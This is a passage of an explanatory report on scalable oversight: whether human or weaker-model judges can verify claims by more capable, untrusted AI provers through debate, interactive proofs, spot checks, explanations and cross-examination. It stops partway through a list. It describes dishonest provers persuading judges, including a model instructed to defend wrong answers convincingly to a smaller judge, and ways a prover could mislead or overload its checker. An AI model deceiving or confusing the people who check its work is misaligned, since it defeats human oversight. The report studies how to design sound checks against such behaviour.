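# Can a human judge verify a machine's claim through a representation built for the purpose?

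## The judge, the machine and what is put before the judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisors cannot do, or cannot fully check, themselves. In many proposed solutions, the machine or a second machine produces something smaller for the person to examine instead of the full work. It might be the record of an argument, a few facts picked out of a large file, a list of faults, or a proof that a computer can check. This report is about whether the person can tell from this smaller thing if the machine's original claim is true. Researchers have studied this question with theorems from the theory of computation and with experiments on people and on weaker models.

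*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reports an early experiment in which both players and the judge were programs. The players debated which handwritten digit a picture showed, using pictures from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. Both players saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Before play began, one player named the right digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single inked pixels, up to a total of six (four in a second version). The player whose digit the judge scored higher based on those pixels won.

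The judge was an image classifier that the researchers had trained in advance to guess digits from randomly chosen pixels. It got 59.4% of the digits right with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When an honest player and a liar each picked half the pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The honest player won a picture only if it would have beaten the liar on every one of the nine wrong digits. Much of the gain, though, came from making the liar commit to a digit at the start. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

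A web post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives an example in which the picture is a 5 and the liar has claimed a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where the 5 could pass for a 6. The honest player then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have no ink, and the judge settles on 5. Liars could, however, easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably to blame, because players could reveal only inked pixels and so the honest one could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

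The researchers used pictures because the dialogue programs of 2018 were too weak to argue in words. Their players did not learn, but searched through possible moves with full access to the judge. By 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues could have Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their experiments with 507 human participants.

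The old digit game is still useful for defining terms because it has all the parts and nothing else. The *judge* is whoever decides whether to accept a claim, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, like the classifier in this game. A *prover* is a more capable machine that makes a claim and supports it, and that nobody has reason to trust. The game has two provers. The six pixels are a *constructed representation*, an object made for the judge to examine in place of the full matter. OpenAI took the full image to represent more information than a person could handle, and each pixel to represent one point in a discussion.

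### What a judge may be shown

Pixels are one case of selected evidence. Irving and colleagues had larger cases in mind, such as a debate over whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first instant. No judge could take in the whole photograph, but each debater could disclose small regions of it. They noted that this works only if debaters cannot falsify what they disclose.

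In the debate experiments of Carro and colleagues, people read a transcript of an exchange in which each debater had three turns of about a hundred words. Nothing in this format stops a debater from writing something false, so the judge depends on the opponent to point it out.

A critique is a list of faults in a piece of work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, in which an AI system wrote reviews of submitted papers. The organisers' questionnaires covered both ways such a review can go wrong, by dwelling on minor issues and by missing things a human reviewer would probably have caught. A critique that names a real fault can save the judge a lot of searching, but the judge learns much less from one that names none, because the critic may have missed a fault or kept quiet about it.

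In an explanation, the machine gives reasons for its answer, as when a language model that helps someone check a news story says why it rates the story false. People easily assume that these reasons describe how the machine reached its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, warn against this assumption, citing work in which models' stated reasoning left out factors that had biased the answer. They conclude that an explanation is useful to a judge only to the extent that its content can be checked against something else.

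A formal proof is a mathematical argument in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. The largest so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it in November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language made for this purpose. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. No one had read all of it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said the proof is extremely likely to be correct and that no human understands it yet.

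The last kind is a report on a model's internal state. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces more text. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the original, the description counts as good. Anthropic used such descriptions in audits of two models before their release, but warned that they can be wrong. An auditor can check a claim about the text the model was reading against the text itself, but has no such original for checking a claim about the model's reasoning.

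So a judge has to take much more on trust when shown a description of an activation, which is one model's account of another model, than when shown a pixel, which is a piece of the real picture.

### Interactive proofs, and the human as an oracle

The idea that a weak judge might reliably check a strong and untrusted machine is older than modern AI. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof* in 1985, and it is often taught with a simple example. Suppose you are colour-blind and hold two balls that look identical to you. A friend claims that they differ in colour. You put them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, bring them out and ask whether you swapped. Your friend can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly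 twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so after twenty correct answers you can be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference.

In the formal version, which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, set out, the judge goes by the name of verifier and is an algorithm with limited time and a supply of random bits, the coin tosses of the example. Prover and verifier exchange messages over a number of rounds about some statement *x*. At the end the verifier looks at the transcript and accepts or rejects. The protocol must have two properties:

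- *Completeness*: if *x* is true, an honest prover can get it accepted. In the strict version the verifier then accepts with probability 1.
- *Soundness*: if *x* is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, a small number that the designer can state in advance.

For the balls, δ after twenty rounds is 1/2²⁰. Soundness must hold whatever the prover does, so it covers every prover, not just typical or tested ones. That includes provers with unlimited computing power, even those much cleverer than the verifier. Versions with two competing provers often start with a slightly weaker requirement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require only that the verifier accept true statements with some fixed probability above one half and false ones with some fixed probability below it. Running the protocol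 many times and taking the majority verdict then brings these probabilities as close to one and zero as one likes.

Some random checks are weaker than the coin toss. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/*J*. This guarantee is weak. With twenty requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, which is almost enough checks to go through the whole list three times. A single error in a long document can be missed in the same way. Much of the theory consists of finding exchanges that expose such an error after only a few checks.

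Around 1990, Adi Shamir completed a proof that an efficient verifier, by questioning one all-powerful prover, can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. The proof applies only to problems with exact mathematical definitions, so it does not establish that a person could check a language model's claims in general by questioning it.

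But "Is this contract fair?" has no exact definition, and the only way to find out what people would say about a clause is to ask them. Theorists model human judgment as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a protocol can query but not look inside. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle can also stand for a web search or a camera reading. Adding an oracle breaks Shamir's theorem. The theorem's proof rewrites the whole computation as a polynomial and has the verifier test it at random points, most of which correspond to no actual input. A formula still has a value at those points, but a person can't give an answer there because there is no question to ask. Theorists have had to look for other methods, the best known of which is debate, where a second prover argues the other side.

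In models that treat the human as an oracle, the human's answers define what is correct, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the human is never wrong on the small questions. Their own model instead makes the human the verifier, who gets tired and may make mistakes when checking. When the human is an oracle, a soundness guarantee means that the verdict will very probably agree with what people would conclude if they made all the small judgments involved. It offers no protection if they would get those judgments wrong.

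### Why people approve work they cannot redo

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and a machine can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. For a third group, even the finished result is too hard to judge, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

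Commercial models increasingly do work of that last kind. Developers train them partly on human feedback: people, or models trained to predict what people would say, rate the outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever rates well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what this would require for a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but an expert's careful reading of an entire contract would yield only one training example. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model learns to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many approaches to training safe AI rely on humans or weaker systems to supervise more capable ones.

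Whoever approves the release of an AI model is also a judge in the sense above, because they rely on reports and test results and cannot inspect everything the model might do. When Anthropic announced its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, on the basis of an automated assessment, alongside other tests. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held that judgment "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

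### Three questions

The process can fail at three points between the machine's claim and the judge's verdict, and each point raises a question to ask about any of these methods.

The judge needs to know whether the object shown matches what the claim is about. The rules of the digit game guaranteed this, since every disclosed pixel had to come from the picture. Nothing comparable guarantees that a summary is faithful to its source, or that a theorem in Lean means what its English description says.

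The judge may not be able to carry out the check. The classifier was trained on randomly chosen pixels, but then had to judge pixels that two opponents had chosen to influence its decision. A person may face a harder check, one that depends on terms they have never met or is too long to complete without a mistake.

In the six-pixel game, a liar arguing for a false claim won 11.1% of the time. That figure is an average over one set of pictures, for a liar that used one search method, and a better liar might win more often. Verification, unlike persuasion, requires a limit on how often any liar could win, which this average doesn't provide.

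## What makes a check count as verification and not persuasion

A judge's acceptance of a claim counts as verification if the procedure would very probably have ended in rejection had the claim been false, whatever the prover said. If a clever enough prover could have got the false claim through, acceptance shows only that this prover was persuasive, though the judge may feel just as sure.

A check can fail to count as verification even when the evidence is truthful and the judge is rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Prosecutor and judge both start from the belief that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena,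 but must by law report every result in full. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and draws the correct conclusions from the result.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation settled every case beyond doubt, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60% of defendants in total, despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

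This judge reaches the right verdict for 70 out of 100 defendants, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. The evidence turned 60 acquittals into convictions without making the judge more accurate.

A judge could protect the innocent by requiring more certainty. One who convicts only when guilt is at least 95% likely would convict at most about 2% of the innocent, however the prosecutor designed the investigation. But that figure depends on the judge's starting belief. If 90% of defendants are guilty, the same standard lets the prosecutor convict up to 47% of the innocent, because so few defendants are innocent that 95% of those convicted would still be guilty. Likewise, if a machine is usually right, a judge could be correctly 95% sure of each claim they accept and still accept nearly half of the false ones. Soundness is a stricter requirement because it limits the share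 of false claims that are accepted, however rare false claims are.

### Rival parties with checkable evidence

The prosecutor in this example has no opponent. A defence lawyer might have ordered different tests, and courts in many countries rely on two opposing sides to bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when this works if the decision-maker can verify the parties' information.

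A judge can sometimes learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose the seller of a house could prove each of its good points with a document. A buyer who knows which documents might exist can treat every missing one as a sign of a fault, which gives the seller a reason to produce all the good ones. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, calls this attitude skepticism: the receiver attributes any gap in the evidence to concealment. Milgrom and Roberts require a judge who thinks strategically, knows what the parties want and is well informed about the matter in question. Someone judging a machine's answer in an unfamiliar field may not know which facts the machine could have shown but didn't.

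Adding a second party is not generally enough for a judge like that, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition may then remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the reason in *Competition in Persuasion*: the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) describe a jury in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* that starts with biased beliefs and mistakes hand-picked statistics for a random sample. In their model, the jury still decides as it would with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

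Competition can also lead companies to reveal less. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better to them, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works well for them or reveal nothing. If both reveal, each sells to 34% of patients, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. If only one reveals, it sells to 20%, while its rival sells to 40%. Each company is therefore better off revealing nothing whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, they would have revealed everything.

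The problem goes away if each company may also publish facts about the other's drug. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition cannot reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want, if each party alone could reveal as much as all of them together. The digit game meets this condition, since both players saw the whole picture and either could reveal any inked pixel. A debate would not meet it if one machine had read files that the other had not.

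Two further assumptions are harder to accept when the judge is a person reading arguments. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out the other side with useless messages, so the worst a party can do is say nothing. They also assume that producing evidence takes no resources. When it does, according to *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, extra experts can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the experts have opposing interests, because each has less reason to look for evidence.

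These results also describe how parties act when each pursues its own interest well. But a soundness guarantee doesn't depend on what the prover wants or how well it plays, which is useful when the prover is a machine whose goals nobody is sure of.

### A review made of small checks

Zhang and colleagues look for that kind of guarantee with a single prover and an ordinary person as the judge. Their example is again the organiser checking a conference schedule. Before the review starts, the organiser fixes the schedule and the records of who is available when, and lists every requirement the schedule must meet. The model's later output cannot change what the organiser will check. If the model revises the schedule, a new review begins.

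In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records and times. Suppose the organiser draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. The model has to point to the two entries, and the organiser compares them with the originals. If Lee starts a half-hour keynote at 10:00 and is due on a panel at 10:15, the check fails, however good the model's explanation is.

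The organiser keeps a score, which starts at 1. Suppose a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the organiser performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. Then the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), even if every mistake by the organiser lets it pass. After each pass, the organiser divides the score by this bound, so passing a weak check, which most false claims would also pass, raises the score only slightly. The organiser rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20. Because people get tired, the number of rounds is limited, and the organiser rejects the claim if the review reaches the limit without a verdict.

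Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure:

- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the probability that the judge ever accepts it is at most δ, whatever strategy the prover uses.
- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and the prover honest, the judge accepts with probability at least *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ. Here *a* is the least probability that the prover answers adequately in a given round, *c* is the least probability that the judge performs that round's check correctly, and *k* is the number of rounds that an error-free review would need. The round limit must allow at least *k* rounds.

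The proof of soundness treats the score as a gambler's money. Passing a check multiplies the money by some factor, and failing one loses all of it. When the claim is false, a pass is too unlikely for the bet to be profitable on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only bets like these has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds even if the bets depend on each other and the gambler picks each one after seeing how the last turned out. The judge can likewise adapt the questions to the conversation, as long as each check still has a known chance of catching a false claim.

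A request for clarification has no such chance of exposing a false claim. If the organiser asks what a session is about, or why the model put two talks in the same room, the model can answer as smoothly for a faulty schedule as for a good one. A false claim would survive the question with probability up to 1, so the score is divided by 1 and doesn't change, but the question still uses up a round. A long and helpful conversation could therefore make the judge much more confident without adding any evidence, and leave fewer rounds for checks that would add some.

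Clarification can still show the judge where to look. Zhang and colleagues let the judge follow up suspicious entries in most rounds and check a randomly drawn requirement in the others, with the probability of a random draw set in advance. The prover can't tell which kind of question it is answering. Passing either kind raises the score by the same amount. The increase is small because the calculation assumes that follow-ups catch nothing and that only random draws have a guaranteed chance of finding a fault.

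This guarantee requires many checks. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements: one for each session's availability, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, which might share a speaker or a room. If the organiser performs each check correctly 90% of the time and accepts a 5% risk, the score needs 332 passes in a row to reach 20. If only one question in five is drawn at random, it needs 1,663 passes, including those on questions that weren't. Zhang and colleagues allow 20 rounds. Even without that limit, the guaranteed chance that a faultless schedule passes 1,663 checks by this organiser is below one in 10⁷⁶. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far quicker.

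### How many checks a person can get through

Human slips make long reviews reject good schedules. In the earlier example, a list of 20 requirements contained one conflict, each random check had a 1 in 20 chance of catching it, and limiting the risk of missing it to 5% took 59 checks. If a very careful organiser performs each check correctly 99% of the time, and the model always answers adequately, a faultless schedule passes only if the organiser makes no slip in 59 checks. The chance of that is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so this organiser would reject almost half of all good schedules.

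Suppose instead that the machine must present its work so that any error, however small, shows up in half of the possible checks. A false claim then passes five checks with probability 1/32, about 3%. A true claim passes the same organiser's five checks with probability 0.99⁵, about 95%. The organiser is no more careful than before, so the different result comes entirely from the form of the representation.

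In the example, slips only cause false alarms, where a true claim is rejected. If a slip could also hide a real error, the organiser with the 1 in 20 checks would need 60 of them instead of 59, and five would still be enough for the other organiser.

Checking a matrix product shows how one check can cover a whole object. A machine claims that multiplying two grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C. Checking one entry of C is easy, but spot checks can easily miss a single wrong entry in a large grid. Rusins Freivalds published a better method in 1977. The judge picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *t* and A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by *t*. Each number in C multiplied by *t* is the sum of a random selection of entries from one row of C. Suppose an entry in the seventh column of C is wrong. If a list misses the error, switching its seventh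 digit between 0 and 1 gives a list that reveals it. So at least half of all lists reveal the error, wherever it is. Theorists have found encodings that spread errors through entire computations in a similar way.

Small checks are only useful if people can do them reliably, and Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of when they can. The probability that a person performs a check correctly is

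*c* = *f*(*e*, *ξ*) · exp(−*ℓ* / *r*(*ξ*)).

Here *e* is the effort spent on the check, *ξ* is the person's expertise and tools, and *ℓ* is the load, or how much the person has to read and keep in mind. More effort and more expertise raise *f*. Expertise also raises *r*, and a higher *r* makes a given load matter less. The person has a fixed amount of effort for the whole review, so each added check leaves less for the others. The limit on rounds accounts for fatigue.

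A longer review therefore lowers the risk of accepting a false claim, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail, and the judge spends less effort on each check. The soundness target sets the minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets the maximum, and sometimes no number meets both. In one of the paper's numerical examples, increasing the judge's effort ninefold raised the maximum only from four checks to ten, while the minimum stayed at two.

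The same model can compare Freivalds' method with redoing the full multiplication. For grids of 20 by 20 numbers, redoing the multiplication is an exact check, but the person in the example does it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The risk of accepting a wrong product could therefore be as high as 6.2%, which misses a 5% target. Five random checks that take the same total effort lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But this comparison depends on loads that the researchers chose. With half the assumed load, the full multiplication also meets both targets, with a risk of at most 3.4%. The researchers have not tested whether people find small checks as easy as the model assumes.

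The researchers did run simulations with language models in both roles, but the judge followed no prescribed checks and kept no score. The prover was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judge was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On 198 difficult science questions, the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the judge accepted it 12 times. When they also told the prover that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the judge accepted the wrong answer 18 times. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the prover argued for whatever it believed, and the judge accepted 32% of the false initial answers without any change but only 25% of the true ones. The low rates on the science questions come from two particular ways of lying, so they don't set an upper limit on how often the judge would accept false answers from a different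 liar or on a different exam.

### Explanations that can and cannot be checked

Someone who doubts a model's answer is more likely to ask for an explanation than to draw random checks from a list. Researchers distinguish explanations that are *plausible* (convincing to the reader) from those that are *faithful* (accurate about how the machine reached its answer). An explanation can have either property without the other. Even if it has both, the judge can't conclude that the answer is right, because a machine may accurately describe a process that sounds sensible but leads to a wrong answer.

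Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only as far as it helps them verify the answer. In their main example, a machine says that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If the machine doesn't show the path, a person can only trust the machine or solve the maze. If it draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than searching. This check can confirm the claim but can't refute it, since a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't show that no other path exists.

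The same kind of explanation can be checkable in one task and not in another. If a machine says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, a judge can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose a machine wrongly says that a film review is favourable, and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The sentence is in the review and may have led the machine to its answer, but a judge who reads only that sentence won't see the error, because the review goes on to call the film terrible.

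To test their idea against existing research, Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from published studies in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. They looked for cases where person and machine together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations in 24 of the comparisons did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, the team did not do better than both the person and the machine alone. In the other three it did, but people did as well when they saw only the machine's answer and its stated confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. In all five comparisons where the explanations did allow verification, the team did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but it would be stronger evidence if Fok and Weld, who classified the explanations themselves, had done so before the studies' results were known.

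Explanations that people can't check may do harm. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised people's trust in the machine, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. The added trust makes results worse when the machine is less accurate than the person, and better when it is more accurate. The improvement can make it look as though people are overseeing the machine when they are only deferring to it.

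A checkable explanation can be useful even from a machine that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a machine that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time, and two people who are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. If both can tell perfectly when the machine is right, they can take its answer in those cases and otherwise rely on themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%. For this purpose, the explanation doesn't have to describe how the machine actually reached its answer, and a justification invented afterward is good enough if it holds up when checked. A complete and accurate list of a large model's internal numbers would be too long for anyone to use.

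Fok and Weld are thinking of machines that make mistakes, but a machine that tries to mislead is harder to check. In a variant of the maze with three exits, the machine has to pick the closest one. Drawing only the path to that exit proves little, so Fok and Weld suggest drawing the shortest path to each exit and letting a person compare them. But the person can see only that the drawn paths are valid and how long they are. A dishonest machine could therefore escape detection by drawing a direct path to the exit it picked and needlessly long paths to the other two. To catch this, the person would need some way to learn of a shorter path, for example from a second machine with a reason to point it out.

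### Whether all checking is persuasion

One objection to distinguishing verification from persuasion is that a judge who has verified a claim has just been persuaded of a few smaller things instead. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and a mathematical proof does that as much as a sales pitch does. Every check also requires the judge to believe something. The person holding the two balls has to believe that the coin was fair, and the conference organiser has to believe that the records are accurate and that the times on the page overlap.

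The judge has to believe these smaller things, but the prover did not supply them. The person with the balls tossed the coin behind their own back, and the organiser fixed the records and wrote the list before the model produced any output. A more eloquent prover could not have changed the coin toss or the list. In the film review, however, the machine chose which sentence the reader would look at.

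Error limits also come in degrees. The limit for the prosecutor's judge is three in seven, the largest share of innocent defendants that any investigation could lead this judge to convict. If the share were higher, the chance of guilt would fall below one half and the judge would stop convicting. For the coloured balls, the chance of accepting a false claim after 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Both judges have been persuaded in Kamenica's sense, but it would be odd to treat their verdicts alike. Fok and Weld likewise place explanations on a spectrum, and expect that a machine which drew only 90% of the path through a maze would still save a person enough work to be useful. Verification is therefore the strong end of a scale, and how small the error has to be depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

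A stated limit holds only if the numbers used to calculate it are right, and some of those numbers describe the judge. Zhang and colleagues require the judge's reliability, *c*, to hold after any conversation and against any prover, including one that gives accurate answers but arranges them so that the judge is more likely to misread them. A success rate averaged over test subjects would not establish this. Suppose an organiser expects to be right 99% of the time and plans five checks that each catch a false claim half the time. The calculated risk of accepting a false claim is about 3%. If the prover can present its records so confusingly that the organiser is right only 60% of the time, and every mistake lets the false claim pass that check, the real risk is about 17%.

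## Debate: narrowing a dispute to one step the judge can check

In a debate, a second machine looks for the first one's mistakes, which a judge questioning a single machine would have to find alone. Under the basic rules Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. Since one debater's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

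"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person choosing a holiday, with one debater answering Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate ends only when one debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

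All the statements the debaters could make, with every possible reply, form a tree. The right answer may depend on the whole tree, which is far too large to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game from there. The score is evidence about the move only because both players were strong, since a bad reply from either could have changed the score even if the move was good.

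A debate stays short because a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. In competitive debating between people, a speaker loses marks for leaving points unanswered. The judge here must not penalize unanswered points, and Irving and colleagues expect this to be hard when a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and the opponent exposes only the misleading one.

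### From one written proof to alternating moves

To work out how far debate could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that has limited time, and assumed that the debaters play perfectly. Without debaters, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve in that time, a class of problems theorists call P.

If one machine may give the judge a written proof, the judge can also handle a larger class of problems, called NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For example, a machine can prove that a conference can be scheduled without conflicts by producing such a schedule.

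A written proof helps less with the claim that a certain schedule is the best possible, since the judge would have to compare it with every other schedule. An opponent makes the claim much easier to test, because if a better schedule exists, the opponent produces it and the judge compares only those two. In logical form, the claim is that *there is* a schedule such that, *for every* rival schedule, the first is at least as good. The first debater chooses the "there is" schedule, and the opponent chooses the "for every" rival.

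Longer debates correspond to longer sentences of this kind, in which "there is" and "for every" alternate many times. When the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Shamir's theorem covers the same class. PSPACE is much larger than NP, on the standard assumption that the two differ.

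Under the 2018 theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a time-limited judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer. The proof is short because it uses an older result, that any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as an alternating sentence of manageable length. The debaters take turns filling in the choices, and the judge checks the simple statement that is left. The first debater always has a winning choice if the sentence is true, and the opponent always has one if it is false.

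The rewriting works by repeatedly halving the disputed computation. Suppose a program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for anyone to follow, but uses so little memory that its complete state at any moment fits on a page. One debater, the defender, claims that the program ends in a certain state and must then give the state halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the run contains an error, and the other debater, the challenger, picks such a half. The defender then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge can check.

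Irving and colleagues also apply halving to counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose a defender claims 26, and says that 15 of them are between 1 and 50 and 11 between 51 and 100. The challenger disputes the second count, which should be 10. The defender now says that 6 are between 51 and 75 and 5 between 76 and 100, and the challenger disputes the last count, which should be 4. However the defender divides a false total, at least one part must be false too. A few rounds later, the defender has to maintain that 91 is prime, and the judge, who until then has only had to check sums, finds that it is 7 × 13.

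Each question in this process is about a real step or a real number, so the method still works when some of the steps are human judgments. Shamir's proof for a single prover, by contrast, relies on questions no person could answer.

### A code review that ends at a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dispute over software might narrow in the same way. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it.

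The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing what it does with that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), saying that the library doesn't behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed where the program will run. The judge can look up the installed version in a moment, without understanding the rest of the change.

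Code is correct if it does the right thing for every input, so a reviewer needs only one failing input to show that it is wrong. The coder then has to supply a trace of the code running on that input, which the reviewer can refute by pointing to a single bad step.

The judge can decide who wins by checking the version number, but that doesn't quite show whether the code is right, because the function might return the correct value even though the coder cited the wrong documentation. The judge can trust the verdict only if an honest coder would have checked the version before citing anything, so the result depends on both models debating well.

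The two models reached the disputed step through several exchanges. *Cross-examination*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020, can get there in one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it out in three steps:

1. The defender writes out every step of the work that leads to its answer.
2. The challenger names one step as wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
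3. The judge reads only that step and those entries, and decides whether the step follows from them. If it does, the defender wins, and otherwise the challenger wins.

In the code review, the coder would write out the full trace, including which version of the library is installed and what its documentation says. The reviewer would point to the line about the version.

This works because a false answer means that at least one step in the record doesn't follow from the entries before it. An honest challenger can find that step by redoing the work. A dishonest challenger has no bad step to point to if the record is correct.

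The defender must not be able to change the record after learning which step the challenger will dispute. Otherwise it could adjust the neighbouring entries until that step looked right, moving the error somewhere else. One way to prevent this is to question separate copies of the defender that can't communicate. A copy that hasn't heard the challenge can't tailor its answer to it, and copies that are making up a story are likely to contradict each other.

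### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge has to read, measured in bits (single zeros or ones). The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The length of the transcript doesn't count, because only machines have to write it.

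Their main method applies cross-examination to a circuit, a network of simple parts called gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Any fixed computation can be written as a circuit whose last gate outputs the answer.

Take a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million. The defender claims that the answer is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. The challenger then gives the number of one gate. The judge reads:

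- 20 bits for the number of the gate, since 20 bits are enough to number 2²⁰ gates
- 1 bit for the value that the defender gave this gate
- 2 bits for the values of its two inputs

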